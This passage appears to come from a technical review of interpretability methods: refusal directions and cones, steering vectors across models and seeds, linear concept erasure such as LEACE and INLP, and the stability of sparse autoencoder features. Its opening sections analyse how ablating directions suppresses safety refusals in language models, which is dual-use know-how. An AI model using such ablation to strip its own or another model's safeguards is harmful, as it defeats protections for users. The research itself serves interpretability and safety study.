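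Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, challenged this by learning directions with gradient descent from random starts. They found whole regions of directions that influence refusal. Each region is a cone, the set of all vectors

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero,

where the bᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors. They identified cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, although directions sampled from larger cones were less consistently effective.

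Searches that stopped at random points in the same cone would return noticeably different vectors, all of which work. Two directions drawn uniformly from a two-dimensional cone of this kind have an average cosine similarity of 0.81, and two from a five-dimensional cone average 0.70.

Perpendicular directions might seem to represent separate mechanisms, since ablating v leaves the component along a perpendicular direction r unchanged:

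r·(h − (v·h)v) = r·h − (v·h)(r·v) = r·h.

But this holds only at the layer where v is ablated. The next layer computes h + F(h), and the component of F(h) along r can depend on the component of h along v. If F(h) contains a term k(v·h)r, ablating v removes k(v·h) from the component along r one layer later. Wollschläger and colleagues learned a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means and found that ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers.

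They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions meet it if ablating either one does not change the cosine similarity between the activations and the other direction at any layer considered. They found several refusal directions that approximately met this criterion, and concluded that several independent mechanisms drive refusal. They also noted that they trained all the directions towards the same target texts, which may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

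None of this refutes the claim that one direction suffices, because one direction can suffice even if others do too. A small example shows how different directions can pass the same tests. Suppose a model refuses whenever two coordinates, a and b, add up to more than 1.5. Harmless requests give a = b = 0 and harmful ones give a = b = 1. Ablating either coordinate on a harmful request leaves a sum of 1, which is too low for refusal. Adding 2 to either coordinate makes the model refuse a harmless request. Both directions therefore pass both tests, as does every direction between them, and together these directions form a two-dimensional cone.

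Yet the model in this example has only one refusal mechanism, which responds to a + b, a quantity proportional to the component along a single direction. The two coordinates are also independent, since removing one leaves the other unchanged. A cone, or even a pair of independent directions, can therefore come from a single refusal mechanism with several inputs. The findings of Wollschläger and colleagues are still evidence against the stronger claim that the direction found by Arditi and colleagues is the only one.

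A better way to challenge the claim that the direction is sufficient is to look for refusals it does not control. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) does this by comparing refusals that come from safety training with refusals that follow an instruction to decline every request. The paper defines the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of dimensions that can reliably both induce and suppress it. Control should improve as dimensions are added up to that number, then level off.

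Safety refusals had a steering dimensionality of one in both models tested, which agrees with Arditi and colleagues. For refusals in general contexts, even five dimensions were not enough. Removing the subspace had little effect on these refusals in Llama-3.1-8B and made the text less coherent in Qwen2.5-3B. Directions built from safety refusals also had little influence on instructed refusals. A claim about "refusal" that holds for one population of prompts may therefore not hold for another, even when the replies look alike.

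A steering dimensionality of one is compatible with a five-dimensional cone, because steering dimensionality is the fewest directions needed, while the cone's dimension describes how widely the working directions spread. Wang and colleagues themselves report that directions constructed in different ways worked for safety refusals. But two of their three constructions, the average difference between contrastive pairs and the first singular vector of those differences, give nearly the same direction when the differences mostly point the same way. In that case, success with both would be weak evidence that the working directions are distinct.

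The negative result for general refusals is also limited. A behaviour counts as five-dimensional if some five-dimensional subspace controls it, but the experiments tested only the subspaces that three constructions returned. A direct search by gradient descent might find a better one. The study sampled several replies to each prompt but did not repeat the construction with other contrastive prompts, so it did not measure how stable the subspaces are.

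A difference between two models also means little unless it is clearly larger than the variation between repeated searches on each model.

### The same method on other models

A direction can give the same result in every repetition on one model and still reflect a peculiarity of that model. In *Steering off Course* (2025), Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues reran three published methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The original studies covered only a few models.

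Two of the methods compress worked examples into a vector. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) on prompts that demonstrate a task, such as giving antonyms. A task vector is the hidden state from one such prompt. Adding a function vector to the model's activations, or replacing an activation with a task vector, should let the model do the task without examples. The results varied widely across models. Da Silva and colleagues searched every layer for both methods, and for function vectors they also searched over the number of heads and the strength. Many models still showed no improvement, and some got worse. Poorly chosen settings are therefore unlikely to explain most of the failures.

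The third method, DoLa, adjusts the output by comparing the final layer's token probabilities with those read from an earlier layer, so it uses internal activations without editing them. On a test of truthfulness, the share of probability given to true answers rose from 0.41 to 0.52 on the original Llama 7B and from 0.37 to 0.52 on Pythia 6.9B. It changed by at most 0.01 on six other models. It fell from 0.58 to 0.51 on Qwen 2 7B and from 0.63 to 0.46 on Qwen 2 72B. These results use the best settings found in a search, which should favour the method.

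Even the success on Llama was smaller than first reported. The original paper reported 0.64 instead of 0.52 because it added up scores that were not proper log-probabilities, so an answer's length could raise or lower its total. The researchers suggest that DoLa failed elsewhere because it relies on factual knowledge building up gradually over the layers. In the models they inspected, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers stayed low and then rose at the same layer, so comparing with an earlier layer does little to show which answer is true.

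Models from different families differ in training data, architecture, vocabulary and size all at once. The experiment shows that these methods do not generalise reliably, but it doesn't measure how much the results would change if a laboratory trained the same model again with a new seed.

### The same model trained again

Retraining a model, unlike repeating a search on a fixed model, can change the coordinates of the residual stream, which are largely arbitrary. If a rotation R is applied after every matrix that writes to the residual stream, and its inverse before every matrix that reads from it, each activation h in the stream becomes Rh but the model's outputs stay the same. (This is exact if normalisation only rescales the vector. If it also subtracts the average coordinate, R has to leave that average unchanged.) A new training run is therefore unlikely to arrive at the old coordinates.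 A steering vector v in one model could correspond to Rv in the other, and in 512 dimensions the cosine similarity between a vector and a randomly rotated copy is usually between -0.09 and 0.09.

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, looked for such rotations in a two-layer transformer trained on bracket matching and in nine Pythia-70m models trained with different seeds. For each pair of models, McCann ran the same text through both and found the rotation that brings one model's activations as close as possible to the other's.

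At most layers, an SAE trained on one Pythia model reconstructed the other models' activations less accurately than a constant guess would. With a rotation fitted to align the models' activations, the SAE explained 85% to 99% of the variance. The fitted rotations were about as far from the identity (31.99) as predicted for random rotations (32.00). This is consistent with each model's coordinates being arbitrary, although fitting a rotation between two unrelated sets of activations could also give a random-looking result.

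High explained variance does not show that the individual features match. On the bracket-matching model, the SAE also explained 94% to 98% of the variance of random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. A rotation that aligns only the covariances could therefore account for most of the recovery. Correlating the activations of individual features across models is a stricter test. On Pythia, the average correlation rose from between 0.01 and 0.08 before rotation to between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, depending on the layer. Rotation recovers some of the shared structure, but many features still respond to different text.

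Another result is hard to reconcile with random rotations. McCann trained a separate SAE on each Pythia model and found that the closest feature directions in two models had an average cosine above 0.9 at intermediate layers, without any rotation to align them. If the coordinates were unrelated, the best match among about 4,000 features should have a cosine of about 0.16. McCann explains this by proposing that the decoders align while the encoders read from rotated coordinates, but a decoder has to rebuild the activation in the same coordinates that its encoder reads. The SAEs may instead have all started from the same initial weights, with decoders that stayed close to them. Training each model's SAE from a different seed would test that.

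For steering, McCann computed difference-in-means vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers in one Pythia model and added them, without rotation, to the others. The vectors changed the other models' output probabilities 1.8 to 10 times as much as the original model's. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, but KL divergence measures only how much the probabilities change, so it can't show that a positive-sentiment vector made the text negative.

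A direction can carry over between bracket-matching models when they share the weights that read it. In one group, all five models shared frozen input and output weights. A vector for nesting depth, which the output weights read directly, had almost the same effect in the other models as in the model it came from. A second vector needed about four times the strength in the other models, and a third vector reduced their accuracy at a strength that had no effect in its original model.

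The paper's abstract states that the fitted rotation also transfers steering vectors, but the steering experiments used only unrotated ones, so this claim remains untested. Sutter and colleagues did not need to transfer directions between their five Pythia models because they ran a new search in each. A difference in means can also be recomputed in each model. It rotates with the activations, so if h becomes Rh, then μ⁺ − μ⁻ becomes R(μ⁺ − μ⁻). A researcher could compute v in one model and w in the other, fit R on unrelated text, and compare w with Rv. A cosine near 1 would mean that retraining had changed only the coordinates of the direction. If the cosine were low but v and w steered their own models equally well, retraining would have preserved the effect but not the direction.

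## Repeated fits of concept erasure

Many directions can suppress refusal, so two searches for one can end in different places. Linear concept erasure allows less freedom. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that a map r(h) = Ph + b erases a two-valued concept from activations if and only if

Pδ = 0, with δ = μ₁ − μ₀,

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean activations for the two values. This is the earlier condition that the two means coincide after the edit, and the proof measures a classifier's success by a convex loss, such as log loss. Every successful linear eraser therefore removes δ, and two successful fits on the same data can differ only in what else they change.

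### Three algorithms

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear probe to predict the concept, removes the direction of the probe's weight vector from the activations, and trains a new probe on the result. It repeats this until the probe does no better than guessing, or for a preset number of rounds. The number of rounds determines how many dimensions are removed. If the probe starts from random weights and training stops before it converges, a new seed changes the first weight vector. The second probe is then trained on different activations, so a small difference can grow over the rounds.

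Adversarial erasure, in the version known as RLACE, fixes the number of dimensions to remove and trains a projection P against a classifier with weights θ:

max over P, min over θ, of E[loss(θ·Ph, c)],

where c is the value of the concept. Gradient steps improve the classifier and also adjust P to make the best classifier as bad as possible. The starting weights, the order of the data and the final step can all affect the result. For a two-valued concept, an orthogonal projection that removes one dimension and succeeds must remove δ itself, so successful runs should agree. If the researcher allows 33 dimensions, the other 32 are unnecessary for linear erasure, and the seed may determine which ones go.

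LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) has a closed formula:

r(h) = h − W⁺QW(h − μ).

Here μ is the overall mean, W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Q projects onto the directions in which the rescaled activations covary with the concept. For a two-valued concept and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, this simplifies to

r(h) = h − [w·(h − μ) / (w·δ)] δ, with w = Σ⁻¹δ.

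Like directional ablation, LEACE subtracts a multiple of δ, but w determines the multiple. Belrose and colleagues proved that no other map of the form Ph + b erases the concept with a smaller mean squared change to the activations. The formula has no random step, so a second fit differs only if the data differ.

### How a second sample changes the edit

A two-dimensional example, adapted from one by Belrose and colleagues, shows what the covariance does. Let c be +1 or −1, let h₁ be +1 or −1 independently of c, and let h₂ = h₁ + c. The four equally common activations are (1, 2) and (−1, 0) for c = +1, and (1, 0) and (−1, −2) for c = −1. Then μ = (0, 0), δ = (0, 2) and

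Σ = [[1, 1], [1, 2]], which gives w = (−2, 2) and r(h) = (h₁, h₁).

LEACE keeps the part of h₂ that h₁ predicts. Suppose a second laboratory collects prompts on which h₂ = c, with no contribution from h₁. The difference in means is still (0, 2), but Σ is the identity matrix, so w = (0, 2) and r(h) = (h₁, 0).

Both maps erase c from both samples because δ is the same. But the first map moves the activation (1, 0) to (1, 1), while the second leaves it unchanged. If later layers use h₂, the two laboratories will measure different effects of "removing c" from the same model.

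INLP does worse on the first sample. The best classifier is h₂ − h₁, which equals c. Projecting out that direction leaves h₁ + h₂, which takes the values 3 and −1 for c = +1, and 1 and −3 for c = −1. Thresholding this sum at 2 still classifies three of the four activations correctly, so INLP runs a second round and removes the only remaining dimension, which destroys h₁ even though it carried no information about c.

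LEACE probably needs more data than a difference in means to give a stable result, because it also uses an estimate of the covariance matrix Σ. At a width of 4,096, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, while the difference in means, δ, has 4,096. Belrose and colleagues fitted LEACE on about 4.2 million tokens for their experiments on language models.

### Readers and data that the guarantee leaves out

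The guarantee applies to the distribution that supplied the means. If the means in a new dataset differ by (0.2, 2) instead of (0, 2), the first laboratory's map leaves a difference of (0.2, 0.2) and the second's leaves (0.2, 0). A linear classifier can exploit either difference. Groups can also have equal averages over a whole sample but differ within parts of it. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove gender from biographies encoded by BERT, a model trained to fill in masked words. A newly fitted classifier still identified the same occupation at different rates for men and women, with a typical gap of 0.158, compared with 0.198 before erasure.

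Even a linear classifier can sometimes beat chance, because accuracy is not a convex loss. Suppose one class has the values −1, −1 and 2, and the other has 1, 1 and −2. Both classes average zero, so training on log loss gives a weight of zero, but a threshold at zero still classifies two thirds of the values correctly.

Nonlinear readers are a much bigger gap. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, trained small neural networks to recover a concept after LEACE and after their own method, LEOPARD. LEOPARD learns an orthogonal projection that makes the whole distribution of activations similar for each value of the concept, instead of only the mean. The version shown here applies a form of LEACE first. The numbers are percentages of correct predictions:

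| Data and concept | Unedited | LEACE | LEOPARD | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings, gender | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 96.3 ± 0.1 | 51.8 ± 0.9 | 50.0 |
| Biographies, gender | 99.4 ± 0.0 | 98.6 ± 0.1 | 55.9 ± 0.3 | 53.5 |
| Tweets, dialect | 88.0 ± 0.1 | 84.5 ± 0.5 | 57.2 ± 0.3 | 50.0 |

LEACE hardly hindered these networks. The later layers of a language model are also nonlinear, so they may still be able to use a concept after LEACE has hidden it from every linear classifier. LEOPARD hid the concept much better, but it kept only 150 of 768 dimensions for the biographies. Accuracy at predicting occupation fell from 80.0% to 65.5%, compared with 79.8% after LEACE.

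### How much do repeated fits vary?

The small deviations in the table come from five runs, but they are probably weak evidence of how much the eraser varies when refitted. LEOPARD starts from a fixed matrix, and on the word embeddings each training step uses the whole training set, so that fit has no obvious source of randomness. The spread in the word-embedding results most likely comes from the networks trained to recover gender. Saillenfest and Lemberger also give no spread for measures that depend only on the eraser, such as how well it preserves each word's neighbours.

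Other choices changed the results by more than these deviations. With 200 dimensions kept and no LEACE, gender accuracy on the word embeddings was 77.5 ± 0.5% when each training step used the full dataset and 74.3 ± 0.3% with batches of 2,048. Saillenfest and Lemberger also reimplemented FaRM, an earlier nonlinear eraser, and measured a gender accuracy of 58.8 ± 0.2% on the biographies, while FaRM's developers had published 55.6%. That difference is 16 times the reported standard deviation, although the two results on the tweets agreed to within one standard deviation.

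Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, did refit the eraser. For each concept, they fitted LEACE on three random splits of the data and repeated the evaluation three times per split. They kept the part of each activation that survives erasure, filled in the erased component from other contexts, and measured how much the model's next-word probabilities still revealed about the concept. The share of the original information removed was:

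| Concept | Model | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Singular or plural verb, English | GPT-2 Large | 0.78 ± 0.04 |
| Singular or plural verb, English | Llama 2 7B | 0.76 ± 0.05 |
| Grammatical gender, French | French GPT-2 | 0.57 ± 0.04 |

Results for four sentiment concepts in restaurant reviews ranged from 0.29 to 0.84, so they varied far more with the choice of concept and model than with repetition. The deviations pool the splits with the repeated evaluations, although only a new split can change LEACE. Each deviation is calculated from nine values but only three different erasers, which is too few to estimate precisely how much refitting matters.

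Guerner and colleagues attribute the remaining information to either correlated features or nonlinear encoding. Another possible cause is that they fitted the number and gender erasers on human-written sentences but tested them on activations from text the models generated.

The same paper comes closest to comparing repeated INLP and LEACE fits. Its benchmark, CEBaB, consists of restaurant reviews that people edited to change only one aspect, such as the food. An eraser does well if removing that aspect from a sentiment classifier's activations changes the classifier's output in the same way as the edit did. With only positive and negative labels, the error over random restarts was 0.52 ± 0.05 for INLP and 0.36 ± 0.01 for LEACE with BERT, and 0.49 ± 0.04 and 0.31 ± 0.01 with GPT-2. INLP's larger spread would be expected from its extra random steps. But the restarts may also repeat steps other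 than fitting the eraser, and the spreads were often equal with finer sentiment scales.

*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looks for a signal in the activations that distinguishes correct from incorrect answers to questions about common misconceptions. RLACE and INLP differed greatly in this study. The score is the probability that a detector ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance.

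| Model | Before erasure | After RLACE | After 32 rounds of INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.75 |

Overfitting is a likely reason why 32 rounds of INLP failed, even though removing one dimension is enough in theory. On GPT-2, the first probe scored 1.00 on its training data, but detection on new questions was only 0.77. Its weight vector must partly reflect chance patterns in the sample, so ablating it partly removes noise instead of the concept. A new split of the questions would produce different chance patterns.

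Cho and colleagues used three seeds for their detection experiments but only one seed (42) for their causal experiments, which include erasure, steering and distributed alignment search. They rely instead on a large test set, with 617 questions for steering, but the size of the test set cannot show whether a second RLACE run would find the same projection.

None of these papers reports a dedicated seed study, which would refit INLP or RLACE on fixed data with only the seed changed, then compare both the subspaces removed and the effects on the model. Based on the theory, RLACE runs that remove one dimension should remove nearly the same subspace. RLACE runs that remove more dimensions than the concept needs, and long INLP runs, could remove quite different subspaces.

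### The dispute over amnesic probing

A probe can find information that the model never uses. In 2021, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues therefore proposed *Amnesic Probing*, which removes a concept from the activations and measures how much the model's behaviour changes. They used INLP to remove concepts from BERT. A year later, Kumar, Tan and Sharma argued in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that INLP also damages useful information about other properties. If so, a drop in performance could come from that damage rather than from removing the concept.

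Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT with both INLP and LEACE, erasing at one layer at a time. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 dimensions, nearly half of the activation, yet a classifier could still predict part of speech better than chance. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. The largest effect was at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE. A researcher using only INLP could have rerun the experiment many times and kept finding the largest effect at layer 6.

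(A first version of these results showed BERT improving after the erasure of a random subspace. Someone had typed its unedited accuracy as 0.892 instead of 0.928. No number of seeds would have caught that.)

In a second experiment, they erased part of speech at every layer of seven larger language models. They fitted the erasers in order from the first layer up, because each edit changes the activations that the next layer receives. The comparison was with SAL, an earlier method that uses an orthogonal projection. For a two-valued concept, SAL amounts to directional ablation of δ. Both methods satisfy the same linear guarantee. The measure is bits per byte of text, the logarithm of perplexity, so higher numbers mean worse predictions:

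| Model | Unedited | Random subspace | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Across the seven models, SAL increased the loss 1.2 to 2.5 times as much as LEACE did. Since both methods prevent linear classifiers from detecting part of speech, Belrose and colleagues attribute the difference to SAL damaging other information more. They point out that someone who had used only SAL would have overestimated the importance of part of speech.

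LEACE may also overestimate how much a model relies on the erased concept. It makes the smallest possible change to the activations, but this need not change the model's behaviour the least. After LEACE erased part of speech, three of the four Pythia models predicted text worse than a table of token frequencies would. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information could still use those frequencies, so some of the drop in performance probably comes from activations that the later layers cannot process properly.

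The table has no error bars. With about 4.2 million tokens for fitting and as many for testing, sampling noise is probably small, but an implementation detail could matter more. At some layers, the plain LEACE formula made the activations grow until the computation failed, so a laboratory that used only the published formula might get no result. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by blending the LEACE matrix with an orthogonal projection wherever erasure would increase the total variance.

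### Completeness and selectivity

To measure both the erasure and the collateral damage, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, trained separate validation probes on unedited activations. Completeness measures how closely the probe's output for the target concept matches the intended one. If the edit should remove a concept with k values, the intended output is a uniform distribution, and

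completeness = 1 − [k/(k − 1)] · TV(probe output, uniform),

where TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. Selectivity is 1 minus the change in the probe's output for another property, scaled so that the largest possible change gives zero. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two.

They tested BERT on choosing a singular or plural verb. The target was the number of the subject, and the property to preserve was the number of another noun just before the verb. These are the results at the last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting:

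| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, 8 dimensions | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE, 33 dimensions | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |

AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP, but it moves the activation across their boundaries instead of removing a component. This move turns a singular subject into a plural one. The standard errors are below 0.002 and appear to reflect the number of test sentences, not repeated fits.

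INLP may have removed the concept despite its low completeness. For a concept with two values, a completeness of 0.33 means that the probe gave one value a probability of about 0.83 on average. If it gave "singular" 0.83 for every sentence, completeness would be 0.33 even though the probe's output carried no information about number. Canby and colleagues suggest that completeness is low because the edited activations are unlike anything in the probes' training data, since no real sentence has a subject without number.

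The same problem affects the model's later layers, since they also learned from unedited activations. An erasure experiment therefore needs both a probe trained before the edit, which is a reasonable proxy for what those layers will extract from the edited activations, and a probe trained afterwards, which shows what information is still available.

### When does a drop show that the model used the concept?

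Answering this requires measuring the model's own output. The detection scores of Cho and colleagues cannot be used, because they come from classifiers that take the activations as input. A successful linear eraser reduces such a classifier to chance accuracy for any concept, whether or not the model uses it.

If the output does not change after erasure, the model may still be using the concept nonlinearly. If performance drops, the eraser may have removed something correlated with the concept. Guerner and colleagues illustrate the second problem with a toy language in which "go" appears only in the singular and "walk" only in the plural. An eraser fitted on such text removes number and also part of the difference between the two verbs. Refitting it on more text from the same source would give the same eraser and the same misleading drop. Text in which both verbs appear in both forms would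 separate number from the choice of verb.

An erasure effect can also repeat across fits without resembling the effect of actually changing the concept. Guerner and colleagues measured how far the direction of the estimated effect was from that of the real effect for GPT-2 on the restaurant reviews. The error was 1.00 ± 0.00 for both INLP and LEACE, about what unrelated directions would give.

A drop in performance after erasure is good evidence that a model uses the concept when the drop is much larger than that from erasing a random subspace of the same size, affects mainly the behaviour that needs the concept, and recurs with another erasure method and with data that break the main correlations. The part-of-speech results meet only some of these conditions. They show that the models depend on the subspace that linear classifiers use to predict part of speech, but not how much of that dependence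 is on part of speech itself. The size of the effect also varies too much between LEACE and SAL to estimate this.

Reversing a concept can give clearer evidence than erasing it. In a choice between a singular and a plural verb, general damage should push accuracy towards 50%. AlterRep lowered BERT's accuracy from 98.6% to nearly zero at most settings, so BERT was choosing the verb that matched the reversed grammatical number. When Guerner and colleagues set the single dimension found by LEACE to singular or plural in GPT-2 Large and Llama 2, the models chose the corresponding verb almost as reliably as they had chosen the correct one before the edit. The same procedure failed for grammatical gender in French.

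## Retrained sparse autoencoders and the features that return

Unlike LEACE, a sparse autoencoder has no closed-form solution, so two laboratories can train on the same data and get different dictionaries. A researcher who edits one feature therefore needs to know whether another training run would have found the same feature.

### Training and matching

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise

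L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α S(z),

averaged over millions or billions of activations. Here ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction of h, S(z) is a penalty on codes with many active features, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The classic ReLU version uses the L1 penalty, S(z) = Σ z_i. Training also keeps every dictionary direction at length one, because an SAE could otherwise avoid the penalty by shrinking its activations and lengthening its directions.

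A TopK SAE drops the penalty and instead keeps the k largest activations for each token, setting the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit across a whole batch of tokens instead of to each one, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature.

The order of the features is arbitrary, so feature 12 in one SAE may correspond to feature 9,000 in another. To pair them, researchers compute the cosine between every feature direction in one SAE and every feature direction in the other. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one assignment with the highest total cosine. A pair usually counts as the same feature if its cosine is at least 0.7.

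A cosine threshold of 0.7 is far above chance. Among 16,384 random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the best match for a given direction would have a cosine of only about 0.14. But 0.7 is lenient for an intervention, because at that cosine about half of one direction's squared length is perpendicular to the other direction.

Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines which activations switch it on, and a decoder direction, which an edit adds or removes. If two features match only in their decoder directions, steering with them pushes activations in similar directions, but they may respond to different text. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) examines whether matched features also act alike by comparing their effects on a model's output.

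### What two seeds share

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched features between SAEs twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and counted a feature as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features, trained on the output of a feed-forward block in Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

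Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of returning in each new run, only 0.58⁸, or 1.3%, would have gone unmatched. Features must therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to return.

A feature with a convincing explanation may not return when an SAE is retrained. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each feature, then tested how well the description predicted where the feature was active. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. The feature matched to it in the other SAE responded to short strings inside longer words, and the two had a cosine similarity of 0.10.

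Larger dictionaries and larger values of k reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. On GPT-2, SAEs trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies found that SAEs trained on GPT-2 with different seeds shared over 90% of their features, but those studies used smaller ReLU dictionaries.

A shared seed can also make SAEs look more similar, as may have happened with McCann's. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. They suspect this helped another team match features between adjacent layers of Gemma 2.

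### Ninety-six seeds

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, enough to estimate each feature's chance of returning in a new run. Each SAE had 16,384 features and k = 64, and was trained on a billion tokens. All runs received the activations in the same order, so they differed only in their starting weights.

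One SAE serves as the anchor. The reappearance probability of its feature i, with decoder direction d_i, is

p_i = P(max_j cos(d_i, d_j′) ≥ 0.7),

where d_j′ runs over the decoder directions of a new SAE. The estimate is p̂_i = X_i/95, where X_i is the number of the other 95 SAEs that contain a match. Its standard error is at most about 0.05.

The mean estimated return rate was close to 0.75. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it returns in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it returns in at most 5%. In two of their summaries for this configuration, 45% and 52% of features are stable and 8% and 10% are unstable, which leaves 38% to 47% in between. For the mean to be 0.75, the features in between must return in roughly 60% to 65% of runs on average.

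The share of unstable features varies a lot between models, from 0.5% at layer 18 of Gemma-2 2B with 16,384 features to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M with 65,536. In GPT-2, deeper layers had fewer unstable features. More training lowered the unstable share in the main GPT-2 setting until it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

### Why 30% and 75% are compatible

The mean of p̂ estimates what fraction of an SAE's features will return in one new run. It is therefore the same kind of quantity as the share that Paulo and Belrose measured, but the conditions differed:

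| Study and model | Site | Features | Rule for a match | Share returning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | feed-forward block | 131,000 | encoder and decoder, same partner | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia-160M | feed-forward block | 32,768 | encoder and decoder, same partner | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-2 | residual stream | 16,384 | decoder, any partner | about 75% |

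Letting several features match the same partner probably explains little of the gap. Both teams compared one-to-one matching with a simple search for the nearest direction and got nearly the same results.

Requiring encoders as well as decoders to match can greatly reduce the share of features that have a match. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) applied both rules to SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits. It found a match for 48% of features by decoder direction alone, but for only 1.7% when the encoders also had to match. The effect may be smaller in the SAEs of Paulo and Belrose, where encoder and decoder cosines were strongly correlated. Nobody has varied the model, the dictionary size and the matching rule one at a time, so how much each contributes to the gap is unknown.

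### How much do the unstable features matter?

Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of stable or unstable features from the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much worse it became. Stable features were active on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%, so they removed four unstable features for every stable one. By those averages, the unstable sets accounted for about 1.6 times as many activations as the stable sets. Removing the unstable sets still reduced the explained variance only slightly, much less than removing the stable sets did.

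When the researchers replaced GPT-2's residual stream with the incomplete reconstruction, losing stable features also harmed next-token prediction far more than losing unstable ones.

Unstable features also tend to respond to spelling. Among features with good automatic explanations, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of explanations for unstable features and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable features and 32% for stable ones. A typical unstable feature responds to words containing "cran", and a typical stable one responds to the phrase "no longer". GPT-5 distinguished the two groups with 88% accuracy from the explanations alone.

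These are averages over random sets of features and ordinary text. A researcher usually picks a feature because it seems to control one behaviour, and an unstable feature could strongly affect that behaviour while barely changing the average loss.

### Different axes for the same subspace

A feature may fail to return because the new SAE describes the same part of activation space with different axes. Suppose that some activations are spread evenly over a plane. One run ends with dictionary directions pointing east and north, and another with directions pointing northeast and northwest. Describing a typical point takes two coefficients in either system, so neither reconstruction nor sparsity favours one pair of axes. (Some coefficients are negative, which a standard SAE would have to handle with extra features.)

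Both pairs span the same plane, but the best cosine between a direction in one pair and a direction in the other is 0.71, which only just counts as a match. With three dimensions, every match can disappear. The directions

(2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3

are perpendicular to each other and span the same space as the three coordinate axes. Yet none of them has a cosine above 0.67 with any axis. Matching feature by feature would find no overlap between these two dictionaries, although their subspaces are identical. Ablating all three directions would be the same edit in both runs, but ablating just one would not.

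The ambiguity disappears if the activations lie mostly along the east and north axes. Describing each activation then takes one coefficient with those axes but two with the diagonal axes, so sparsity favours east and north.

Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this ambiguity in GPT-2. They compared equally large sets of stable and unstable features by effective rank, which here measures how many dimensions the decoder directions spread over. The effective rank was about 620 out of 768 for the stable sets and 450 to 500 for the unstable ones. The leading dimensions of one SAE's unstable features also accounted for another SAE's unstable features almost as well as for its own.

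However, even a random 450-dimensional subspace would contain 59% of the squared length of a typical direction in GPT-2, so two subspaces of that size must overlap considerably. The agreement is more informative when only a few leading dimensions are compared, because chance would then produce little overlap.

To test whether ambiguous axes could cause instability, the researchers built artificial 32-dimensional activations, each the sum of eight features drawn from a known set of 100. Eighty of the features pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but the 20 in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25. The subspace the SAEs learned for those 20 was more similar across seeds than expected by chance.

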